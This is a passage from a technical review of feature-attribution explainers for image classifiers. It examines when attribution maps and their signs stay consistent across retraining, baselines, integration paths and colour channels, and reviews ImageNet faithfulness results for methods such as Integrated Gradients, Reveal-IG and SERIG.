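| Seizure | 0.33 (0.30) | 0.59 (0.24) |
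| Warfarin | 0.73 (0.12) | 0.97 (0.11) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.61 (0.61) | 0.89 (0.90) |
| Colorectal Histology | 0.92 (0.00) | 0.91 (0.00) |

The baseline, which is the similarity between one network's maps for two different pictures, matters most for Fashion-MNIST. Maps of the same picture have a correlation of 0.61 after the seed changes, but maps of two different pictures in the same network are equally similar. On SSIM, maps of the same picture from two networks score 0.25, lower than the 0.50 for two different pictures in one network. The networks still share something specific to each picture, because about 1.3 of the top five pixels match between networks, compared with none between different pictures.

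For the tissue images, the maps were much more consistent, and removing one training example changed them about as much as a new seed did. Different predictions can't explain most of the disagreement on Fashion-MNIST, since only 6% of the test pictures received different classes from any two of the networks compared. On German Credit, some inputs counted for the prediction in one network and against it in another. Black and colleagues found that averaging over several networks made the attributions more consistent.

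Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared different architectures. Their networks predict how authentic people will find an AI-generated image, on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than ImageNet classes. The researchers took six pretrained networks, including ResNet152 and EfficientNetB3, left their weights unchanged, and trained a small network on top of each to predict the ratings. They trained each small network ten times, with different seeds and different splits of the 1,367 images.

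Within an architecture, the maps were typically stable across the ten trained versions. This is a weaker test than full retraining, because the versions share all their visual features and differ only in the small network on top.

Agreement between architectures was generally weak, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps from each architecture before comparing architectures, so random differences between training runs probably don't explain the weak agreement.

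### Why two different maps can both be right

A reliable explainer can produce different maps after retraining, because two networks can use different features to give a photograph the same label. Suppose every fire engine in the training set is red and has a ladder. One network might learn to recognise the colour and another the ladder. Both would label the photographs correctly, and a good explainer should produce a different map for each network.

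Black and colleagues prove that a classifier's labels put almost no limit on its gradients. For any classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, a new score can be built from an unrelated function $g$ whose values stay between −1 and 1. The new score is $g + 2$ where the original score is positive and $g - 2$ where it is negative. It always has the same sign as the original, so the labels match for every input. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so the new classifier has the gradients of $g$, except in a narrow band near the border between the classes, where the score has to cross zero.

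The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such different networks. It also guarantees only that the labels match, whereas two trained ImageNet classifiers often have similar probabilities too. Re Depaolini and Hasson provide a real example of networks that predict well for different reasons. Their VGG networks predicted authenticity well mainly by tracking image quality rather than features specific to authenticity.

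For a deterministic explainer with fixed settings, sampling error can't explain why the maps of two networks differ. For LIME or SmoothGrad, it could be part of the reason, but we can measure how much. Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be the average squared distance between the maps from two runs on one network, averaged over both networks, and $D_{\text{different}}$ the same quantity for two runs on different networks. If the random draws are independent, the part due to the networks is

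$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}$$

Even when a difference in attributions comes entirely from the networks, the explainer may be exaggerating an unimportant difference between them. Suppose one network's score is $a$, the brightness of a single pixel, and a retrained network's score is $a + 0.001\sin(2000a)$. The scores never differ by more than 0.001, but the first gradient is always 1, while the second is $1 + 2\cos(2000a)$, which ranges from −1 to 3. Both gradients are correct, but Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would give attributions that differ by at most 0.001, which better reflects how similar the networks are. Large disagreement after retraining can therefore be a good reason to choose another explainer, even if the first one made no errors.

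We can check whether two different maps are right by testing each on its own network. In the fire engine example, covering the ladder should lower the second network's score much more than the first's. In a test of this kind on ImageNet, Fel and colleagues replaced random sets of pixels, each covering 15% of the photograph, and correlated the drop in the score with the sum of those pixels' attributions. Damaging the networks barely changed these correlations, although it lowered MeGe and ReCo. An explainer's maps can therefore stay about as faithful to their own network while agreeing less with the maps of other networks.

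Similar maps from two networks can also be misleading. Bansal and colleagues found that the gradient maps of the ordinary and robust ResNet-50 had an average SSIM of only 0.24. SmoothGrad made the ordinary network's maps more like the robust network's gradient maps as the number of noisy copies increased. Guided Backprop, which passes only positive signals back through the network, raised the average SSIM to 0.38. The networks themselves had not changed, so the smoother maps made them harder to tell apart.

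## What the sign of an attribution means and when it is consistent

Two attribution maps can highlight the same pixels and still disagree about whether those pixels count for or against the class. The simplest measure of this is sign agreement, the share of pixels that have the same sign in both maps. For maps $\phi$ and $\psi$ with $N$ entries,

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\phi_i) = \operatorname{sign}(\psi_i)\big]$$

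where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the signs match and 0 if they don't.

Zero attributions need a separate rule. Gradient times input gives an attribution of 0 to every pixel stored as 0. If such pixels fill 30% of a photograph and the software counts two zeros as a match, sign agreement can't fall below 0.3, even if the signs disagree at every other pixel. It's safer to leave out pixels that are zero in both maps and report how many there were.

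Sign agreement can differ sharply from measures of overall similarity. Cosine similarity, for example, multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two maps, so it is 1 for maps with the same pattern. These are three maps of a four-pixel image:

| Map | Attributions | Cosine similarity with A | Sign agreement with A | Top-2 sign agreement with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
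| A | 0.9, 0.1, −0.1, −0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9, −0.1, 0.1, −0.9 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.1, 0.9, −0.9, −0.1 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 |

Map B differs from A only in two faint pixels, which hardly affect the cosine similarity but make up half of the signs. Map C has the same signs as A, but its largest magnitudes are at different pixels. One compromise is to weight each pixel by its magnitude in map A, which gives B a sign agreement of 0.9 and leaves C at 1.

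The last column uses a measure from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. If $T_\phi$ and $T_\psi$ are the sets of the $k$ entries with the largest magnitude in each map, then

$$\text{top-}k\text{ sign agreement} = \frac{\big|\{i \in T_\phi \cap T_\psi : \operatorname{sign}(\phi_i) = \operatorname{sign}(\psi_i)\}\big|}{k}$$

Ranking pixels by magnitude includes strong evidence against the class, unlike the top-100 overlap that FASS uses. But a low score can mean that the maps have different top pixels or that they share top pixels with opposite signs. For example, map C scores 0 although none of its signs changed. Dividing by the number of shared pixels instead of $k$ would measure only sign agreement.

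Krishna and colleagues based the measure on interviews with 25 data scientists, 19 of whom said that explanations disagree if their top features have different signs. One described a rejected loan application in which a bankruptcy counted towards the rejection in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers don't consider top-$k$ measures meaningful for single pixels, and on ImageNet they applied them only to superpixels.

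### Comparing maps with each other and with the classifier

What a change of sign means depends on how the two maps came about:

| What differs between the maps | What a change of sign may mean |
|---|---|
| A slight alteration of the image | The classifier responds differently to the new image, or the explainer is unstable |
| The explainer's random draws | Sampling error |
| The classifier, after retraining | The networks use the pixel differently, or the explainer exaggerates a small difference |
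| The explainer | The explainers answer different questions, or one of them is inaccurate |

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) argues that attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure effects in different ways, and less because some methods are better than others. Its evidence comes from simulated tabular data rather than images.

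All of these comparisons set one map against another, so none of them shows whether a sign is right. An explainer that gave every pixel a plus would have perfect sign agreement across images, runs and networks. To test the sign itself, a researcher has to change the pixel and see what the classifier does. Ancona and colleagues define the effect of input $i$ as the drop in the score after setting that input to zero:

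$$\Delta_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

A plus is correct by this test if $\Delta_i$ is positive, which means that removing the input lowers the score.

*PointExplainer* (Wang, Nõmm and colleagues, 2025) uses a score called direction alignment, the share of parts for which the attribution and the measured effect have the same sign. Its classifier diagnoses Parkinson's disease from hand-drawn spirals. Each drawing was divided into 11 segments, and a segment was masked by moving all its points to its centre, so testing every segment of a drawing took only 11 altered copies.

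Testing each input of an ImageNet photograph separately would take 150,528 altered images, and the effect of one input may be too small to measure. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), very small changes to single features sometimes left the model's output unchanged because of rounding.

Measuring pixels one at a time also misses evidence that the image contains twice. Suppose a score equals $a + b$ but can't exceed 1, and both pixels are at 1. Removing either pixel changes nothing, so both measured effects are 0. Removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel +0.5, which reasonably describes their joint effect but would fail a one-pixel test. Masking larger regions helps if the duplicates are close together.

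### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two unrelated maps agree on half of their signs if plus and minus are equally common. If a share $q$ of the pixels is positive in one map and a share $r$ in the other, the chance level is

$$qr + (1 - q)(1 - r)$$

If 80% of the pixels in each of two maps are positive and their signs are independent, the expected sign agreement is 0.68. An agreement of 0.68 could therefore reflect real consistency in one study and only chance in another, and readers can't tell which unless both studies report the share of positive pixels.

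Most attributions are neither fixed nor completely random. Suppose a pixel's attribution varies from run to run according to a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. In any one run, it has the same sign as $m$ with probability

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Two independent runs agree if both have the sign of $m$ or both have the opposite sign:

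$$P(\text{two runs agree}) = p^2 + (1 - p)^2$$

For ten runs, the exponents become 10.

| $\lvert m\rvert / s$ | $p$ | Two runs agree | All ten runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.99 |

A typical attribution has to be about twice as large as its random variation, $s$, before its sign is reliable. For SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP, using four times as many samples halves $s$, which doubles the ratio of the attribution to $s$. A pixel with a ratio of 0.5 therefore needs 16 times as many samples to reach 2. If a pixel's true average attribution is zero, two runs will agree on its sign half the time, no matter how many samples they use.

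The top row shows why pictures of only the pixels with a consistent sign can mislead. Even if every sign were random, about 98 of the 50,176 pixels in a map would have the same sign in all ten runs, and about 5,500 would have the same sign in at least eight. Neighbouring pixels often change sign together, which doesn't alter the average of 98 but would make the consistent pixels form clumps that a viewer could mistake for part of an object.

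Two runs also can't show how the disagreement is distributed across pixels. An average sign agreement of 0.73 could mean that every pixel has a ratio of 1, or that 46% of the pixels never change sign and the rest have random signs. Ten runs would distinguish these cases, because 18% of the pixels would keep the same sign in all ten runs in the first case and 46% in the second.

The same calculation works for altered images if $s$ is the variation from one alteration to the next, though taking more samples wouldn't reduce that variation. The normal distribution is only an approximation. In the $|a - b|$ example, the gradient is either +1 or −1. The formula for two runs still holds there if $p$ is the share of runs with the more common sign.

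### The sign depends on the output

As in the earlier tabby example, an input can get a plus on the logit and a minus on the probability. If a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, with logits $2x$ and $5x$, raising $x$ raises the cat logit but lowers the probability of "cat", from 50% at $x = 0$ to about 5% at $x = 1$. The general relationship is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

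With the plain gradient, a positive attribution for a class's logit means that raising the input raises that logit. A positive attribution for the class's probability means that the logit's slope is greater than the probability-weighted average slope of all the logits. At $x = 0$, the cat logit's slope is 2 and the weighted average is 3.5, so the gradient of the cat probability is 0.5 × (2 − 3.5) = −0.75.

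The sign on the logit can even change without any change in the predictions. If we subtract $3x$ from both logits, they become $-x$ and $2x$. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so every probability stays the same, but the input now gets a minus for "cat" on the logit too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function to every logit can change the logit gradients in any way. They conclude that a single logit's gradient is meaningless by itself.

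Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. They took the total activity in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied it by 10, and added it to every logit. The altered network gave the same probabilities, but when they used Grad-CAM on its logits to locate a soccer ball, the map highlighted the top-left corner of the photograph. Grad-CAM maps computed from the probabilities didn't change.

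Lerma and Lucas suggest that something similar could arise by accident, because both versions of the network have the same training loss. Their example shows only that this is possible, since they built the extra term deliberately. Ordinary training may not produce one large enough to matter.

To explain why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look so orderly, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a logit partly measures how typical an image is of its class. A positive attribution on a patch of fur could then mean that the fur makes the photograph more typical of a tabby, even if it doesn't help distinguish a tabby from a tiger cat. They found support for this idea in experiments on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, but didn't test it on ImageNet.

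One solution is to explain the difference between two logits, such as tabby minus tiger cat. Any term that the network adds to both logits cancels out, and a positive attribution clearly means evidence for tabby over tiger cat. The attributions still depend on which alternative class the user picks. A paper needs to state which output it explains. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that work on attribution often leaves this unclear, although the choice affected explainers' scores in its own tests.

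### The sign depends on the zero point

Many explainers multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or by its distance from a baseline, so the sign depends on what counts as zero. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 0.3 and a gradient of 2. Gradient times input gives

$$0.3 \times 2 = +0.6$$

Software for ImageNet classifiers usually subtracts the average red value in the training images, 0.485, before the image enters the network. If the explainer uses this shifted value, the attribution becomes

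$$(0.3 - 0.485) \times 2 = -0.37$$

The photograph, the prediction and the gradient are the same in both cases. Every red value between 0 and 0.485 changes sign, and brighter values keep theirs. The software usually also divides the pixel value by the standard deviation, but this makes no difference because it multiplies the gradient by the same number.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested how shifting pixel values affects attributions on MNIST digits. They trained a small network on pixel values from 0 to 1, then adjusted the first-layer biases in a copy so that it gave the same outputs and gradients for the same digits stored as −1 to 0. Gradient times input still produced different maps for the two networks, and so did Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both when the baseline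 was a black image, because black shifted from 0 to −1 along with the digits.

They then shifted the digits by a faint drawing of a cat instead of a constant. The outputs still matched, but the cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with either baseline. The black baseline failed this time because it was a uniform image, while the true counterpart of the old black image was black plus the cat. If they had moved the baseline by the cat as well, the map would have stayed the same, since

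$$(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$$

for any shift $m$. The experiment is therefore a good reason to specify the baseline as a picture rather than as a number. It doesn't show that Integrated Gradients is unreliable once the picture is fixed.

Choosing a baseline image is hard because the sign of an attribution can depend on it. Take a linear classifier in which a mid-grey pixel has a weight of 2. The pixel's attribution is 2 × (0.5 − 0) = +1 against a black baseline and 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1 against a white one. Brightness raises the class score in both cases, but the pixel is brighter than black and darker than white. With a linear classifier, switching from a black baseline to a white one reverses the sign of every pixel's attribution, unless the pixel is itself black or white or has zero weight.

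A simulation by Koenen and Wright shows how many signs can depend on the baseline. One of their variables has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds its value to the outcome. If the network has learned this exactly, about 98% of the variable's attributions are positive when the baseline is zero, but half are negative when the baseline is the mean. Zero is appropriate for measuring what the variable contributed in total, and the mean for measuring whether the variable was higher or lower than usual.

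GradientSHAP draws its baselines at random, so the sign can also change from run to run. With a linear classifier, whose gradient never changes, and five baselines from real photographs, the average baseline for a red value would vary by roughly 0.1 between runs (the usual standard deviation of 0.229 divided by the square root of 5). A red value of 0.3 is nearly two such deviations below the mean of 0.485, so two runs would agree on the sign of its attribution about 93% of the time. At a red value of 0.45, which is closer to the mean, they would agree only about 54% of the time.

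### The sign depends on the path from baseline to image

A plus from Integrated Gradients doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the score. Take the function

$$f(x) = 3x - x^2$$

with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. The score rises from 0 to a peak of 2.25 at $x = 1.5$ and then falls to 2. The slope $3 - 2x$ drops steadily from 3 to −1, so its average is 1, and Integrated Gradients gives 2 × 1 = +2. The local slope is −1.

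Both signs match the classifier's behavior when each is tested with the kind of change it describes. Removing the input lowers the score from 2 to 0, which is consistent with the positive sign. Raising the input to 2.1 also lowers the score, to 1.89, which is consistent with the negative slope. The positive sign is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that increasing the input would raise the score.

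Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions are an unreliable guide to the local slope for any method that is complete and handles sums of separate effects consistently, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. For example, if a function has one input, with value 2 and baseline 0, completeness forces the attribution to be $f(2) - f(0)$. If $f(2) = 2$, changing $f(0)$ from 0 to 5 changes the attribution from +2 to −3, even if the function stays the same near 2. It follows that, for a sufficiently flexible family of models, no rule for inferring the local slope from the attribution can beat random guessing on every model.

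That is a worst case, which trained classifiers might not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at an average case, using the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have different signs with a probability between 25% and 50% if the average of $x^n$ over the baselines is between ½ and 1.

For $n = 2$, baselines that average 0 and have an average square of 0.75 give an attribution of $0.25a - 1$ and a slope of $2a - 1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, and the probability of this is 31%, which is within the stated range. But their condition isn't enough to guarantee a probability in that range. A single baseline of 0.866 also has a square of 0.75, but it gives an attribution of about $0.25a - 0.134$. The signs then differ only when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 0.536, which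 has a probability of about 1%. When the baseline is close to the input, the attribution is nearly a local measure, so the two signs rarely differ.

With several inputs, the route from the baseline to the image matters as well as the endpoints. Suppose the score is $b(2a - 1)$, the baseline is black and both pixels end at 1:

| Route | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten $a$ first, then $b$ | 0 | +1 |
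| Brighten $b$ first, then $a$ | +2 | −1 |
| Brighten both together (Integrated Gradients) | +1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1, the full change in the score. Pixel $b$ raises the class score when $a$ is bright and lowers it when $a$ is dark, so the sign of its attribution depends on how bright $a$ is when $b$ changes. This is why Guided Integrated Gradients, which uses an adaptive path, can give a different sign from ordinary Integrated Gradients even when both are computed correctly.

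IDGI changes the meaning of the sign because it divides up the change in score using squared gradients, which are never negative. On the earlier two-pixel classifier $2a - 3b$, Integrated Gradients gave +1.0 and −1.5, a total fall of 0.5. IDGI splits that fall in the ratio 4 to 9, giving about −0.15 and −0.35. Pixel $a$ raises the score but gets a negative attribution because the total score fell.

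*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* defends ignoring the gradient's sign, as its own explainer does. It argues that the sign of the final attribution is meaningful, but that the gradient's sign at a single point on the path is not, because it can flip from one point to the next. Ignoring the gradient's sign does remove that source of noise. But when the score moves in only one direction along the path, such an explainer gives every pixel with a nonzero attribution the same sign. Its signs could then agree perfectly across altered images without showing which pixels help the class and which hurt it.

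### The sign depends on how the colour channels are combined

When software adds up a pixel's red, green and blue attributions, the larger side decides the sign. Suppose a slight change to the image has this effect:

| | Red | Green | Blue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| After | +0.40 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

The pixel's sign changes even though all three channels keep theirs. Sign agreement is 1 if the researcher counts channels and 0 if they count pixels. If the software used the value of the largest-magnitude channel instead of the sum of the channels, the pixel would be positive both times.

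Adding the channels can also make the sign steadier. If all three have the same average attribution and vary independently, their sum has three times the average but $\sqrt{3}$ times the standard deviation. If the ratio of average to standard deviation is 1 in each channel, it is 1.73 for the pixel, and the probability that two runs agree on the sign rises from 0.73 to 0.92. Sign agreement over 150,528 channel values is therefore not comparable with sign agreement over 50,176 pixels, even when both come from the same maps.

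## What ImageNet experiments show about the sign

If an explainer's signs are accurate, using them should improve its scores on faithfulness tests. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, scored the same attribution maps with and without their signs. They used 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per class, and two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

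Seven of the eight explainers they compared were existing methods. The eighth was their own, Reveal-IG, which resembles Integrated Gradients but averages the logit over random images at each point on the path:

$$G(t) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[S_c(\mu(t) + \sigma(t)\,\epsilon)\big]$$

At the start, $\mu$ is the average colour and the noise $\sigma$ is 1, so the images are almost pure noise. At the end, $\mu$ is the photograph and $\sigma$ is 0.25, or about 15 of 255 brightness steps. The attributions add up to the change in $G$, so they explain the network's average response to slightly noisy copies of the photograph, not the exact logit for the photograph itself.

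### Insertion and deletion with and without signs

The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores its pixels one group at a time, highest-ranked first. The deletion test starts from the original photograph and blurs the pixels in the same order. With a good ranking, the class score rises quickly during insertion and falls quickly during deletion, so Murphy and Shrestha subtract the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

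The ImageNet experiments ranked the pixels in two ways. The absolute ranking ignores signs, and the positive-only ranking sets negative attributions to zero. If three pixels have attributions of +3, +1 and −4, the −4 pixel comes first in the absolute ranking and last in the positive-only one.

| Explainer | ResNet-50, absolute | ResNet-50, positive only | ViT-B/16, absolute | ViT-B/16, positive only |
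|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.020 | 0.326 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| Expected gradients | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.149 | 0.198 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.225 | 0.243 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.280 | 0.260 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.366 | 0.269 |
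| Reveal-IG | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.377 | 0.495 |

Reveal-IG and Blur Integrated Gradients are nearly tied on the absolute ranking, but on both networks Reveal-IG scores about twice as high as the runner-up on the positive-only ranking. Murphy and Shrestha conclude that explainers differ most when the test uses the sign, and that Reveal-IG's main advantage is more accurate signs.

The first conclusion depends on including Reveal-IG. The other seven explainers' scores are closer together on the positive-only ranking than on the absolute one for both networks. The gap is also small in the share of positive attribution that falls inside the object, another measure that uses the sign. On ResNet-50, Reveal-IG scored 0.60 and Integrated Decision Gradients 0.61.

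SmoothGrad loses nearly 90% of its test score on ResNet-50 when the ranking uses signs, but its signs may still be correct. The test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels. Restoring a pixel may darken it, which lowers the class score if the pixel's gradient is positive. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem because its signs are relative to the average colour, not to the blurred copy.

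Blur Integrated Gradients doesn't have this mismatch, because its path starts from the same amount of blur that the test uses. Its score on ResNet-50 still falls from 0.199 to 0.085, so its signs are probably a poor guide to which pixels help the class.

The positive-only ranking tests positive attributions more thoroughly than negative ones. It sets all negative attributions to zero, so the order of those pixels is arbitrary, and a pixel with strong evidence against the class counts the same as one with almost none.

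Murphy and Shrestha used a better test of negative attributions on three tabular datasets (bike rentals, house prices and wine). They revealed the features in descending order of attribution, then in ascending order, and measured the gap between the two prediction curves. KernelSHAP, which approximates SHAP values without gradients, scored highest on all three datasets. Reveal-IG came second on two, but ordinary Integrated Gradients slightly outscored it on house prices. Reveal-IG's large lead on ImageNet may therefore not extend to other kinds of data.

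### Sensitivity-n

Sensitivity-n, a test from Ancona and colleagues, uses both pluses and minuses. The researcher removes a random set $T$ of $n$ pixels, adds up their attributions, and compares the sum with the drop in the logit. Repeating this for many sets gives a correlation:

$$\text{Sensitivity-}n = \operatorname{corr}_T\left(\sum_{i \in T}\phi_i,\ \ S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\text{without } T})\right)$$

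If the attributions of the removed pixels add up to −2, for example, removing them should raise the logit by 2. Integrated Gradients would score a perfect 1 on a linear classifier if the test replaced the removed pixels with the method's baseline values.

On ImageNet, all the correlations were close to zero. Reveal-IG had the highest, 0.080 on ResNet-50 and 0.081 on ViT-B/16. Guided Integrated Gradients had 0.036 and 0.034, and Integrated Gradients had 0.020 and 0.023. The correlations for the gradient and SmoothGrad were slightly negative on both networks.

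A correlation of 0.080 means that the attributions account for about 0.6% of the variation in the logit change. If the two quantities followed a joint normal distribution, a set with an above-average total attribution would produce an above-average drop in the logit about 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Integrated Gradients, the figure would be 50.6%.

These percentages are for sets of pixels, so they don't mean that nearly half of all pixels have the wrong sign. In a large random set, the positive and negative attributions mostly cancel out. Removing scattered pixels also creates an unnatural image, which can change the logit in ways that can't be predicted by summing attributions. Both effects depend on the size of the sets, which Murphy and Shrestha's description of the test doesn't give.

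### Where Reveal-IG's advantage comes from

Murphy and Shrestha also varied the noise left at the end of Reveal-IG's path on ResNet-50:

| Final noise | Absolute ranking | Positive-only ranking | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.035 |
| 0.0625 | 0.170 | 0.194 | 0.070 |
| 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.177 | 0.054 |

With almost no final noise, Reveal-IG performs about as well as Guided Integrated Gradients on both tests that use the sign. Most of its lead therefore comes from explaining the network's average response to noisy copies of the image. Attributions for this average may have more accurate signs because they depend less on how the network behaves at any single image.

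A signed attribution can also reflect the network's behaviour far from the photograph. In a two-input example, Murphy and Shrestha moved a bump in a function's output around a circle, always far from the point they were explaining. The Integrated Gradients attribution changed considerably when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point. Reveal-IG showed the same effect, but more weakly. On 100 ImageNet photographs, most of the Integrated Gradients attribution came from the early part of the path, where the images are still close to the baseline, while most of the Reveal-IG attribution came from the late part.

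### Restoring the gradient's sign at each path step

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tests the sign at a different level. At each step on the path from baseline to photograph, its explainer, ERIG, divides the change in score among the pixels, with larger shares for larger squared gradients. A signed variant, SERIG, multiplies each pixel's share by the sign of its gradient at that step:

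$$\text{ERIG: } \phi_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta S^{(k)} \qquad \text{SERIG: } \phi_i = \sum_k \operatorname{sign}\big(g_i^{(k)}\big)\,w_i^{(k)}\,\delta S^{(k)}$$

Here $w_i^{(k)}$ is pixel $i$'s share at step $k$, $g_i^{(k)}$ is its gradient, and $\delta S^{(k)}$ is the change in the score.

A final ERIG attribution can be negative even though the method ignores the gradient's sign at each step. Suppose the score rises by 3 and then falls by 1. A pixel with a 10% share of the rise and a 50% share of the fall gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

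In SERIG, contributions from different steps can cancel. If a background pixel's gradient alternates in sign over four steps and each contribution has magnitude 0.2, the pixel's total is 0 in SERIG and 0.8 in ERIG. An object pixel whose gradient stays positive gets 0.8 in both. The paper suggests this is why SERIG's maps match objects better, but it illustrates the idea with hypothetical numbers and doesn't measure how often signs alternate on objects and backgrounds.

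The table shows how the results on ImageNet changed from ERIG to SERIG. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by their combined area. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the map correctly marks as object or background. Lower values are better for deletion and relative change.

| Network | Overlap with object | Pixel accuracy | Insertion | Deletion | Relative change |
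|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.51 | 0.69 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.75 | 4.9 → 12.0 |
| EVA-02 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.71 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.42 | 0.54 → 0.80 | 1.6 → 10.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.16 → 0.22 | 0.65 → 0.53 | 0.41 → 0.31 | 0.36 → 0.70 | 2.2 → 21.2 |
| EfficientNet | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.60 → 0.51 | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.46 → 0.71 | 1.3 → 16.0 |
| ResNet101 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.31 | 0.33 → 0.70 | 1.1 → 41.6 |
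| DeiT3 | 0.12 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.49 | 0.73 → 0.44 | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.8 → 10.2 |

SERIG's higher overlap is weak evidence that it finds the object, because pixel accuracy fell to about 0.5 on every network. A map that marked half the pixels at random would also have a pixel accuracy of 0.5. If the object covered 30% of the photograph, that random map would have an overlap of 0.15/0.65, or 0.23. SERIG may score higher on overlap only because it marks more of the image.

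Including the sign makes the attributions less stable because the sign flips when the gradient crosses zero. If a gradient moves from +0.001 to −0.001, the pixel's share of the score change stays almost the same, but its contribution goes from plus that share to minus that share. Max-sensitivity rose by a factor of about 2 on ViT-Base, 49 on ResNet101 and 200 on DeiT3. The maps also became noisier. On ResNet101, one of the paper's noise measures fell from 16.8 to 11.0, where higher values mean cleaner maps.

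The paper describes SERIG as still much more stable than Integrated Gradients and its Blur and Guided variants, which is true on max-sensitivity, a measure that depends on the scale of the maps. On relative change, Blur Integrated Gradients was more stable than SERIG on five of the six networks, and so was ordinary Integrated Gradients on ResNet101.

Like SERIG, Integrated Gradients keeps gradient signs, yet it beat SERIG on deletion on all six networks and on insertion on four, so the results don't show that keeping signs always makes an explainer less faithful. Integrated Gradients' contributions are proportional to the gradient, so they pass smoothly through zero. SERIG's contributions depend much less on the gradient's size. At the paper's usual setting, gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 get shares that differ by only 1%, so SERIG is often close to just adding up the gradients' signs.

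SERIG can also reverse the sign of the final attribution. The table compares three explainers on two linear classifiers at $a = b = 0.5$, with a black baseline:

| Classifier | Change in score | Integrated Gradients | ERIG | SERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3a - 2b$ | +0.5 | +1.5, −1.0 | +0.42, +0.08 | +0.42, −0.08 |
| $2a - 3b$ | −0.5 | +1.0, −1.5 | −0.08, −0.42 | −0.08, +0.42 |

SERIG's signs match those of Integrated Gradients when the score rises. When the score falls, SERIG multiplies the gradient's sign by a negative change in score, which reverses both signs and gives a plus to the pixel that lowers the score. The class score usually rises along the path to a photograph of that class, so this reversal may not happen often in the ImageNet tests, but it occurs on any stretch of the path where the score falls.

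### Using the sign of the pixel's value

A different approach keeps the gradient as it is and replaces the pixel's value with its sign. In 2021, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked pixels by

$$\phi_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i) \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

and compared the result with a ranking by absolute gradient. They made one copy of the dataset that kept only the highest-ranked pixels and another that kept only the lowest-ranked ones. They then trained a new network on each copy. If the ranking is good, the network trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

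Ordinary networks often failed this test with absolute gradients. On ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful than the highest-ranked ones when the copies kept less than about 40% of the pixels. Networks trained to resist adversarial images passed the test.

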